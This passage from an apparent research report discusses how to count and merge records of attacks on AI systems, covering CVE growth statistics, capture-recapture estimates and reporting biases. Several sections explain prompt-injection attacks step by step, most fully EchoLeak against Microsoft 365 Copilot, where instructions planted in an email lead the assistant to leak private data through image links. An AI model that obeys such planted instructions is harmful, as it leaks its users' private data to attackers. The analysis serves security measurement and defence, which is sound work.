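The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find and group news articles, so its total probably follows press coverage more closely than the AI Incident Database's does. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Widely reported events can appear in both sources, so adding the two totals could count some events twice.

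Deliberate attacks on AI systems make up only a small part of the AI Incident Database, though estimates of the share vary. The two searches by Apruzzese and colleagues returned eight results, or at most 0.5% of the reports. That share is probably too low, because journalists are more likely to write that someone "tricked" a chatbot than to use the term "adversarial machine learning". The Edinburgh comparison gives an upper limit of 29% for incidents involving the vendors it covered.

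Drawing a few hundred incidents at random and applying the codebook to each would give a better estimate. Coders would quickly exclude most of them because there was no attacker. For the rest, they would need to separate attacks on AI systems from harm that people caused by using AI as intended, such as making a fake video of a politician.

A fake video can be used to attack an AI system. Vectra AI describes an ATLAS case study in which attackers targeted the face checks that banks and cryptocurrency platforms use to verify new customers. The attackers used AI software to swap in another person's face, then fed the video to the bank's app through a virtual camera. The app's model accepted it as a live person. This counts as evasion of a deployed AI system, but posting the same video on social media would not.

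MITRE also runs a scheme in which organisations share anonymised incident reports linked to ATLAS techniques. Companies may disclose attacks there that they would not announce publicly. But a vendor and its customer could each report the same event, and anonymity makes such duplicates hard to spot.

### Attacks that use AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or credibly may have. The targets can be any kind of system, so the total is not a count of attacks on AI systems.

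| Year | Reported attacks using AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 |

These figures would be easy to mislabel in a chart. Vectra AI comes close to this mistake when it introduces ATLAS with the statistic that "AI-enabled adversary attacks" rose by 89%. That statistic appears to describe attackers who use AI, whereas ATLAS mostly covers attacks on AI systems.

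The catalogue grades 146 of its 289 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, according to how well the sources establish that the attackers used AI. It also shows how many independent publishers reported each case. Only 57 cases have two or more, so most rest on a single publisher's account. Counts of attacks on AI systems could usefully include the same breakdown.

### Which flaws have attackers used?

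Expel reports exploitation evidence for 4.2% of the AI-related CVEs it tracks. It counts four kinds of evidence: news of exploitation, a listing by CISA, scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), and published code that demonstrates an attack. The last two don't show that attackers have used a flaw, so 4.2% is not necessarily the share of flaws that attackers have used.

Neither an EPSS score nor demonstration code shows that an attack happened. An EPSS score is a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and demonstration code often comes from the researcher who found the flaw. Expel lists 30 flaws with exploit evidence in nine products, not counting the automation tool n8n. Twelve have an EPSS score above 50%, but five score below 10%, including all three in OpenClaw. One flaw in Claude Code scores 0.97%.

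The percentage is also doubtful because it probably describes only the ten products in Expel's table, which has 33 flaws with exploit evidence among 770 records, or 4.3%. If it covered all of the more than 1,250 records, about 53 flaws would have such evidence.

Nine of the ten products have exactly three flaws with evidence, and the tenth, Langflow, has six. Expel presents the three as each product's "top three", which suggests that it limited the list to three rather than reporting the results of a full search. If Expel had listed five flaws for each of the nine products, the share would have been 6.6%.

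CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities has a stricter standard, because CISA requires reliable evidence that attackers have used a flaw. Expel found only "a few" AI entries in it. One, which CISA added on 25 March 2026, is a code injection flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, so the catalogue can't include most attacks on services such as ChatGPT, however often criminals use those attacks.

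Langflow also appears in Kaspersky's report on the second quarter of 2026, which covers flaws exploited by advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, skilled teams of attackers, many of them linked to governments. Kaspersky calls the Langflow case one of the first in which an APT group exploited AI technology. It is right not to call it the first, because a company can only describe attacks that appear in its own data or in public sources.

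None of this is evidence of a new way to attack AI. Expel traces all six Langflow flaws to the same kind of mistake, in which the software runs code or a workflow without properly checking who requested it. The codebook excludes them because they are flaws in AI infrastructure.

The same is true of much of what Microsoft has seen. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) examine attacks on AI systems exposed to the internet, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers collected credentials, secured continued access and mined cryptocurrency. Stolen keys to AI services are valuable to attackers, but a cryptocurrency miner can run on almost any powerful server, whether or not it hosts AI.

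AI-specific attacks may be less common than attacks on infrastructure flaws, or they may leave less evidence. A server hijacked to mine cryptocurrency uses far more processing power than usual, and someone will probably notice. An assistant that follows an instruction hidden in an email may leave only an ordinary-looking log entry. Investigators are therefore likely to find more evidence of infrastructure attacks, even if criminals use both kinds equally often.

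### Coding the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, with steps including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

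In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. That makes the theft a good test of the codebook, because an event can be new to the security industry without involving a new attack on AI.

The tool counts as deployed if Binance's staff could use it. Because it is internal, it would not normally get a CVE record. The remaining answers depend on how the hackers hijacked it, and "hijacked" could mean any of the following.

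| How the hackers could have taken over the tool | Classification | New techniques |
|---|---|---|
| They logged in with a stolen staff account and gave it normal commands | Ordinary intrusion | 0 |
| They used a bug in the software that runs the tool | AI infrastructure flaw | 0 |
| They planted instructions in text the tool read, in a way that researchers had already described | Known attack on a new victim | 0 |
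| They misled the model through a combination of access, mechanism and function that nobody had described | New attack | 1 |

Coders who know only that hackers hijacked an AI tool should record one incident, write "unclear" for whether the attack was AI-specific, and add nothing to the main total. The sham interviews don't change this, because they are ordinary deception. The size of the theft doesn't change it either, although a count of losses would show a large difference between this case and a jailbreak that cost nobody anything.

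The theft does not count as new, even though no exchange had previously lost so much money through its own AI tool. Under the codebook, a change of product doesn't make an attack new, and the same reasoning applies to a change of victim. Only the last row of the table would add to the total.

If investigators later publish the exact steps and these match the last row, coders should move the case from "unclear" to the main total and date it from that publication. If the full account first appeared in February 2027, the case would count as a 2027 attack, even though the money disappeared in October 2026.

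## Combining sources and estimating what they miss

Once coders have collected cases from papers, vulnerability records, vendors, forums and catalogues, they need to merge the entries that describe the same attack. Otherwise one famous attack could add a dozen or more to the total. Coders can also sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many attacks are missing from all of them.

### A record for each case

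Each case needs only a short record. The one below is for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. EchoLeak exploits CVE-2025-32711, the Copilot entry on Jordan's list.

| Field | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Instructions planted in an email make the model put private data in an image's web address, and the chat window sends the data out by loading the image |
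| Target | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| First public date | 11 June 2025 |
| Identifiers | CVE-2025-32711, ATLAS case study AML.CS0059, AI Incident Database reports 5307 and 5329 |
| Evidence | Researchers demonstrated it on the product, with no known use by criminals |

Coders should first split entries that contain several cases. In the OECD's incident monitor, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Another entry, *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026), combines an attack on Copilot with unrelated sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. One ATLAS case study covers 20 flaws in 11 toolkits for building applications on language models.

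The next step is to match exact identifiers, such as CVE numbers, GitHub advisory numbers and the permanent identifiers of papers. This is quick and seldom goes wrong, but many entries share no identifier. Of the last 40 case studies in MITRE's July 2026 data file, only four cite a CVE record and two cite the AI Incident Database.

For the rest, coders have to compare descriptions. Software can suggest likely pairs by matching product, discoverer and approximate date, but a person should read both documents before merging them.

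Coders should link duplicates instead of deleting them. A link can mark two entries as the same case, as the same technique on different products, or as merely related. If coders later change the counting unit, they can recalculate the total without repeating the search. The links also keep a record of which lists contained each case, and any estimate of the missing cases depends on that record.

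### EchoLeak in 13 entries

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attacker sends an email whose instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions misses them. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data, in a link format that a second filter misses. The chat window loads the image automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click anything. Microsoft's settings block images from unknown sites, but the attacker gets around this by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the settings allow.

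Aim Security found the EchoLeak attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the CVE record in a European database, shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April and published the record on 11 June. The description calls the attack "Ai command injection", and the name EchoLeak appears only in the address of a linked page. Searching descriptions for "EchoLeak" or "prompt injection" would therefore miss the record.

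Searching for CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, would also miss CVE-2025-32711, because Microsoft used CWE-74, a general label for injection flaws. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has a copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), with the label CWE-77, for command injection. Microsoft probably changed the label after INCIBE copied the record. The security company Positive Technologies uses its own identifier for the flaw in *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025).

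The AI Incident Database has two reports on EchoLeak, reproduced from BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). Other coverage includes SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Willison's blog post *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Reddy and Gujral's paper has one identifier as a preprint and another in conference proceedings. The cloud security company Aviatrix has a page about the attack, and MITRE added its ATLAS case study on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the disclosure.

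| Kind of source | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases | CVE list, NVD, GCVE, INCIBE, Positive Technologies | 5 |
| Papers | Preprint, conference version | 2 |
| Incident database | Two reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 |
| News and blogs | SiliconANGLE, Willison | 2 |
| Vendor page | Aviatrix | 1 |
| Catalogue | ATLAS case study | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

At least 12 of these entries include the CVE number, so coders could merge nearly all of them in one pass. EchoLeak's entries are unusually easy to merge, since most attacks in ATLAS have no CVE number.

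Merged entries can still contradict each other. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the NVD scored it at 7.5. Aviatrix lists it as "exploited in the wild", but Microsoft found no evidence of that, and CISA's assessment in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none". Coders should record the source of each claim and, for exploitation, rely on Microsoft and CISA unless Aviatrix provides evidence.

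### Similar attacks that should stay separate

The 13 entries describe one vulnerability but probably no new technique. Willison calls EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. ATLAS includes one of those earlier attacks, from November 2023, in which a researcher planted instructions in a shared Google document. The instructions made Bard, Google's chatbot, put the user's conversation in the address of an image. Bard then loaded the image, and the request got past Google's restrictions because it went to a Google-owned domain.

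The Bard attack matches EchoLeak on all three parts of the codebook's test: the attacker controls content that the system reads, the model follows instructions in that content, and loading an image sends the data out. EchoLeak was more dangerous because the victim didn't have to direct the assistant to the planted text, but that difference doesn't make it a separate mechanism under the codebook. Coders should therefore link the two as the same technique on different products.

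An earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot looks even more like a duplicate of EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), it also began with an email and stole data from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link. Researchers discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. The OECD's entry about it, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), mentions Copilot, prompt injection and stolen data, so software that compares descriptions could easily match it to EchoLeak. The two are separate vulnerabilities, and coders should mark them as related.

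Names can also mislead. SearchLeak affects the same product as EchoLeak, but the attacker uses a specially made web link instead of an email, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes, begins with an email but targets ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent itself visits a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen data. Coders would have to decide whether visiting a page and loading an image are different functions, and apply the same answer to every later case.

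### The 2022 combined study

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) was an early attempt to combine sources. It includes 89 attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers. One passage gives the last number as 13, which would make the total 88.

Tidjon and Khomh found the 60 incidents by searching entries from 2018 to 2022 for the word "attack", which returned 64 rows, including four duplicates. Only 13 of the 60 involved any technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK, and merging similar records left eight. Using those eight instead of the 60 would reduce the total from 89 to 37.

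Even among the eight, most are not attacks on AI systems. They include the theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund called the DAO, a drone attack in Libya, and a bank fraud in which criminals cloned a director's voice. Two others are about misleading Tesla's Autopilot and almost certainly describe the same research by Tencent. The 14 papers include laboratory attacks that would fail the codebook's "deployed" test.

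Tidjon and Khomh's figure of 89 is not a count of distinct attacks on deployed AI systems. They wanted to map attackers' techniques, and a loose search is a reasonable way to look for unfamiliar ones.

Some later work also uses several sources without producing such a count. Piao and colleagues compare policies, incidents and papers, and Kaspersky combines vulnerability databases.

### Using the overlap between two lists

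Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are on neither of two lists. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, and later catch a second group. If 30% of the second group have tags, the first group was probably about 30% of the population.

The same reasoning works for attacks. Suppose one list has 120 attacks and another has 80, with 24 in common. The first list contains 30% of the second, so if it also contains 30% of all attacks, there are 400 in total. Chapman's formula corrects this estimate for small numbers:

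N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of attacks on both. The result is 121 × 81 ÷ 25 − 1, or about 391. Since the lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 distinct attacks, about 215 are missing from both.

A standard formula gives the variance of this estimate:

variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]

In this example the variance is about 3,242, so the standard error, its square root, is about 57. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of roughly 279 to 503. This interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that being on one list doesn't affect how likely an attack is to be on the other.

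### Famous attacks and specialised lists

Lists of attacks on AI rarely meet that assumption. Journalists, academics and catalogue editors all wrote about EchoLeak, while an obscure attack on a small company's chatbot may appear in only one blog post. Editors also take cases from each other's sources. MITRE's entry for EchoLeak, for example, cites both the paper and the CVE record. Uneven coverage and shared sources both increase the overlap between lists, which makes the estimate too low.

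Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one list mainly covers attacks on image classifiers and the other mainly covers assistants, few attacks will be on both, and the small overlap will produce a high estimate of missing attacks. The table shows both problems using invented data, with lists of 120 and 80 entries in every case.

| Situation | True total | On both lists | Distinct attacks found | Estimate |
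|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack has the same chance of being listed | 400 | 24 | 176 | 391 |
| Famous attacks are on most lists | 400 | 54 | 146 | 177 |
| The lists specialise | 200 | 30 | 170 | 315 |

In the second row, 100 of the 400 attacks are famous. The first list has 80 famous attacks and 40 obscure ones, and the second has 65 and 15. The estimate is less than half the true total.

The third row has 100 image attacks and 100 assistant attacks. The first list has 90 image attacks and 30 assistant attacks, while the second has 10 and 70. Coders can correct for this difference by estimating each group separately, which gives a total of 198, close to the true 200. Fame is harder to correct for because coders know little about the attacks that nobody noticed.

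A third list can help if it finds cases in a different way. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. Two of the logs often lost records at the same time, while the third recorded the final state of the system. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 test runs kept for analysis when all three logs were used, but in only 10 without the third. CVE records and news reports could have the same problem as the first two logs, because both tend to miss flaws that a vendor fixes quietly.

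### Matching errors and false entries

Matching errors have a large effect because the overlap is usually small. If coders in the first example missed four of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 391 to 466. If they wrongly matched four extra pairs, it would fall to 337.

Theodoro deliberately removed log entries, then estimated the original number. With exact identifiers, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test settings. When the software matched records by what each action did, that share fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in the other. Nothing in the results indicated this drop, so coders who rely on descriptions should have a second person check a sample of matched and unmatched cases.

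Entries that aren't attacks also raise the estimate, because they add to one list without matching anything on the other. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) calculates this error for cases where the other list is complete and correct. If only 75% of a list's entries are genuine, the uncorrected estimate is a third too high. Listing the DAO theft as an attack on AI would introduce this kind of error.

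Coders can also miss matches when two sources add the same attack in different years. If they sorted entries by the date each source added them, EchoLeak would fall in 2025 on the CVE list and 2026 in ATLAS, so it wouldn't match in either year. Using the codebook's publication date for both lists avoids this.

### What population does the estimate describe?

Capture-recapture also needs a closed population, one that stays the same while people compile the lists. The set of all possible attacks on AI is not closed, because every new product makes new attacks possible. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. If this is right, researchers cannot use the overlap between two lists to work out how many remain.

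Coders can instead estimate the number of attacks publicly documented in a given year. That population is closed once the year ends. It leaves out attacks that researchers, vendors or criminals kept secret, which had no chance of appearing on either list.

People have applied the method to software flaws for decades. Eick and colleagues treated each reviewer's findings as a separate capture in 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. They could not check their estimates because they didn't know the true number of flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar idea from Geer in 2015, in which one team looks for vulnerabilities without fixing them and a second team then searches the same code. This works if the code stays the same but is less useful if developers are quickly adding new flaws.

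Researchers have also used capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of security audits by language models. In another study that Theodoro cites, language models looked for labelling errors, and the intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a simple count.

### When to publish the estimate

An estimate is worth publishing if both lists cover the same narrow population, use the same codebook and come from separate searches, and coders have checked the matches. It should appear with its interval, beside the merged count. If the estimate is 391 and the interval runs from 279 to 503, a reader can conclude that the 176 known attacks are well short of the total, but not that the total is 391.

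The CVE list, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database don't meet these conditions for attacks on AI in general. They include different kinds of entry, and some of their material comes from the same reports. A yearly count based on them should report only the merged total, as a minimum. That total is a minimum only if coders have found all the duplicates. In the first example, if coders had missed four matches, the correct total would be 172 distinct attacks instead of 176.

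Capture-recapture is more useful for checking how thorough a search was. Two people could separately search a fixed archive, such as every security advisory that 50 vendors published in 2025. Suppose one finds 60 qualifying attacks and the other finds 50, with 45 in common. Together they found 65, and the formula gives a total of about 67, so they probably missed only a few. The true number could still be higher, because both people may overlook the same badly described attacks.

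## Calculating and explaining the growth rate

Once coders have totals for two years, the growth rate is simple to calculate:

growth = (later total ÷ earlier total) − 1

TrendAI counted 1,583 AI-related CVE records in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025, an increase of 34.6%. The rise could come from more attacks, but also from more AI products, more people testing them or a looser definition of "AI-related".

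The table shows the growth in the yearly totals from Girnus and colleagues. The last column shows how much AI records grew as a share of all CVE records.

| Year | AI records | Growth in AI records | Growth in all CVE records | Growth in AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 178 | | | |
| 2019 | 201 | +12.9% | +2.8% | +9.8% |
| 2020 | 194 | −3.5% | +3.0% | −6.3% |
| 2021 | 539 | +177.8% | +12.8% | +146.3% |
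| 2022 | 569 | +5.6% | +18.8% | −11.1% |
| 2023 | 692 | +21.6% | +10.8% | +9.7% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | +128.8% | +39.1% | +64.4% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | +34.6% | +17.9% | +14.1% |

Growth slowed from 128.8% to 34.6% in 2025, and the number of records added fell from 891 to 547. Girnus and colleagues nevertheless describe 2025 as a year of "sustained acceleration". In one summary point, they also give 34.6% as the increase in the AI share, which rose by only 14%.

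### Small starting numbers

Wallarm's count rose 1,025% in 2024, according to Security Magazine, but this was an increase from only about 39 records to 439. TrendAI's count rose 129% from a larger base of 692.

Wallarm's count grew by 400 records and TrendAI's by 891, but Wallarm's percentage increase is eight times as high. Wallarm's percentage is also very sensitive to its 2023 count. If Wallarm had found ten more records for that year, the increase would have been 796%, and if it had found ten fewer, 1,414%.

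A small starting count can also inflate the growth rates of organisations that publish CVE records. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the first four months of 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 records to 837 (3,119%), while GitHub's rose from 785 to 4,313 (449%). GitHub had the lower growth rate but added more than four times as many records. Gamblin warns that VulnCheck's growth won't continue at that rate because it started from such a small base.

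Percentage growth can't be calculated when the starting number is zero. TrendAI counted no flaws in MCP servers in 2024 and 95 in 2025, so the only sensible way to report that change is to give both numbers.

### Growth in CVE records of every kind

AI records would have increased in 2025 even if AI had received no special attention, because CVE records of every kind increased. TrendAI's AI total is the number of all CVE records multiplied by the AI share, so the growth factors multiply too:

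1.346 = 1.179 × 1.141

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide the growth between the two causes:

0.297 = 0.165 + 0.132

General growth in CVE records therefore accounts for just over 55% of the rise in AI records, and the larger AI share accounts for the rest. Counting actual records gives a similar result. If AI records had grown only as fast as all CVE records, there would have been about 1,867 in 2025. That growth would account for 284 of the 547 extra records, or 52%.

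This calculation assumes that whatever raised the general total also raised the AI total, which was partly untrue in 2024. General growth appears to account for 40% of that year's rise in AI records, but some of that growth came from the Linux project's bug fixes, few of which could have been AI records. Its true share was therefore probably smaller.

The same method works for other sources. In Iyer and colleagues' data on language model attacks, the increase in papers accounts for 89% of the logarithmic growth in new attacks from 2024 to 2025.

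Growth in the CVE list as a whole can also make a forecast of AI records too low. Girnus and colleagues expected between 2,800 and 3,600 AI records in 2026 and thought that AI's share of the list might pass 5%. By mid-November, the list had already gained about 100,000 records that year. If 4.42% of those were about AI, as in 2025, there would be about 4,420 AI records, well above the forecast range. If there were only 3,600, AI's share would have fallen to 3.6%.

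### A single audit

The number of AI records in TrendAI's count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues call this spike "artificial" and trace it to Google's security audits of TensorFlow, its open-source software for building machine learning models. The flaws were real, but the timing of the spike reflects when auditors looked for them rather than when programmers introduced them.

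If AI records had grown at the same rate as all CVE records, there would have been about 219 in 2021. The audits may therefore have added around 320, though this is a rough estimate because the TrendAI report gives no separate total for TensorFlow.

TrendAI's count rose again in 2022, to 569, whereas a one-off audit should raise the count for one year and then let it fall. Girnus and colleagues label 2022 "post-spike normalization", but only the AI share fell that year. Elsewhere they say Google's audits drove the whole period from 2021 to 2023, so the auditors probably kept finding flaws.

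The audits also affect averages over several years. The usual measure is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would turn the first total into the last:

annual growth = (last total ÷ first total)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

From 2018 to 2025, TrendAI's count grew by an average of 43% a year. The average is 61% if the period starts in 2020, just before the audits, and 41% if it starts in 2021. Anyone who quotes an average should therefore explain their choice of starting year.

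### A single product

Kaspersky (2026) reported a tenfold rise in AI flaws in two quarters, from about 94 at the end of 2025 to 935. Part of that rise probably came from the more than 200 OpenClaw records in Kaspersky's full quarterly report.

OpenClaw probably contributed nothing to the starting number, since AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) dates the first OpenClaw record to 1 February 2026. If Kaspersky's total includes 200 OpenClaw records, removing them leaves 735 and reduces the increase from tenfold to almost eightfold.

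OpenClaw supplied about 24% of the added records. It made the rise steeper but didn't cause most of it, since leaving it out reduces the growth by only about a tenth on a logarithmic scale.

General growth in vulnerability disclosures doesn't explain most of the rise either. Google counted 5,045 disclosures of all kinds in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Even if Kaspersky's AI count had grown by the same factor for the same reason, that would account for only about a third of a tenfold rise. The rest could come from new AI products, closer scrutiny of existing ones or changes in what Kaspersky counts as AI.

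The extra flaws were also less severe on average. Kaspersky counted 119 critical flaws in the second quarter, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025, but their share of the total fell from about a quarter to 13%.

Turning Kaspersky's two quarters into a yearly rate would be a mistake, because tenfold growth every six months would produce 93,500 AI flaws in the second quarter of 2027, nearly twice the number of CVE records of all kinds in 2025.

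### Growth in different parts of AI

TrendAI's overall growth was 34.6% in 2025, but growth rates differed widely between its groups. Girnus and colleagues give growth rates for seven groups, but yearly totals for only some of them. The approximate figures in the table are estimates based on their forecasts for 2026.

| Group | Records in 2024 | Records in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 74 | 263 | +255.4% |
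| AI supply chain | 26 | 52 | +100% |
| Language model tools | 419 | 756 | +80.4% |
| AI model security | About 197 | About 347 | +76.1% |
| Machine learning frameworks | About 317 | About 482 | +52.2% |
| Graphics and AI hardware | About 750 | About 909 | +21.6% |
| AI data pipelines | Not given | Not given | −11.4% |
| MCP servers | 0 | 95 | Undefined |

Five of the seven groups with a growth percentage grew faster than the total, because the largest group, graphics and AI hardware, grew by only 21.6%. Without that group, TrendAI's count would have grown by about 46%. If graphics drivers don't belong in an AI count, there are fewer AI flaws than TrendAI reports, but their number is growing faster.

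Records for AI agents grew by the highest percentage, but language model tools gained more records (337, compared with 189). The groups also overlap, so one new record can raise the percentage for several groups. For example, a flaw in an MCP server may also count as an agent flaw. If all 95 MCP records were also in the agent group, the other agent records would have risen from 74 to 168, an increase of 127%.

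### Four biases in vulnerability counts

These problems are older than the current interest in AI. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four biases that affect vulnerability statistics. Christey and Martin both helped maintain large vulnerability databases, and they wrote the paper because they were tired of seeing others misuse the data.

**Selection bias** comes from what researchers choose to examine and which sources a database monitors. In August 2008, one researcher using simple methods caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws, which involve files that point to other files. Google's TensorFlow audits had a similar effect on AI records. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI platforms. Tencent's products accounted for eight of the 35 AI-related submissions to Trend Micro's bounty programme. If Western databases began to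 monitor more Chinese sources, their AI counts would rise even if nobody discovered anything new.

**Publication bias** affects how many of the flaws researchers find become public. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of industrial control systems who stopped publishing flaws and kept them private for a new business. For AI systems, the vendor often decides whether to publish. If OpenAI started assigning CVE identifiers to flaws on its own servers, the number of records for ChatGPT would jump.

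**Abstraction bias** is Christey and Martin's term for differences in how databases divide flaws into entries. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives each its own. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) shows that VulnCheck created a separate record for a timing flaw in OpenClaw, where small differences in response time could help an attacker work out a secret token. Another database might have combined it with every other flaw fixed in the same version. OpenClaw's total of more than 200 entries depends on that choice.

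**Measurement bias** comes from mistakes in checking, rating and describing flaws. Christey and Martin note that analysts often give vague reports the worst possible severity score. TrendAI's count of high- and critical-severity AI records rose 32%, from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025, but almost half of its AI records have no score. If analysts scored a larger share of records in 2025 than in 2024, some of the rise in severe flaws came from scoring more of the records.

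The biases can reinforce each other. A popular new agent attracts researchers, an organisation such as VulnCheck is willing to publish what they find, and each small mistake gets its own record. The agent's total can then climb within weeks, even if an older, less popular agent has just as many flaws.

### AI-assisted searching in 2026

Search effort changed more in 2026 than in any recent year, because AI models became good at finding flaws in software. The clearest example is Firefox. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), Mozilla fixed 61 security bugs in the browser in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, after it began using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all of that jump must have come from better searching, because Firefox's security did not become five times worse in a month.

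Most of the evidence on AI-assisted discovery concerns software in general, but it is also relevant to counts of attacks on AI systems, because researchers can use the same models to examine AI frameworks and agents, many of which are open source.

#### The forecasts

In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 new CVE records for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the 90% interval as 30,012 to 117,673. In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000.

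The size of that increase depends on which February figure is the starting point. Gamblin, who worked on the update, compares a revised total of 65,632 with an earlier forecast of 43,757, an increase of 50%. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) uses the median of 59,427, which makes the increase about 11%. The same article reports that records were running 46.3% above the forecast, a figure based on the lower starting point.

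Both forecasts were far too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 records by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, with seven weeks of the year left. That was already more than twice its total of 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

In mid-November, the total was still inside the wide interval FIRST gave in February, but it probably won't stay there. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, shows 57,883 records for the first eight months, so around 40,000 more arrived in the next ten and a half weeks. At that pace, the total would end the year above 120,000. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different trackers.

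#### New flaws or old ones?

Gamblin attributes the early growth mainly to record-keeping. GitHub had been giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only a GitHub number, and VulnCheck had been assigning identifiers to flaws that no other organisation had claimed. Together they published 4,339 more records from January to April 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That increase is only about two-thirds of the 6,420 records above FIRST's forecast, so Gamblin's claim that the two organisations almost entirely explain why the forecast was too low seems too strong.

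GitHub's own figures suggest that people were also reporting many more flaws. Between January and March, reports on the platform rose to four times the level of the previous 90 days, and the number of people submitting them more than doubled. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the reports, and no project for more than about 7%, so the increase did not come from a single concentrated effort like the TensorFlow audit.

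If reports quadrupled while the number of reporters doubled, reports per person would also double, and each change would account for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Because the number of reporters more than doubled, the increase in reporters accounts for more than half of the growth.

In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) considers better AI models the most likely explanation for GitHub's increase. Garrity also found increases of 563% for Google Chrome and 170% for the Apache Software Foundation, but notes that not every increase is attributable to AI and that the surge could be temporary.

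Garrity and Gamblin may both be right about GitHub, since a project can receive new reports while GitHub adds CVE identifiers to its old advisories. Comparing the date of each advisory with the date of its CVE record would distinguish new reports from late additions. For example, a 2023 advisory with a 2026 record is almost certainly a late addition.

#### How much did AI find?

Estimates of AI's contribution range from under 1% to more than half. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November, less than 0.5% of the year's total. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) identified 186 records of flaws discovered by AI, equal to about 0.5% of the 40,323 records for 2026 up to late July. But VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told a reporter that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing".

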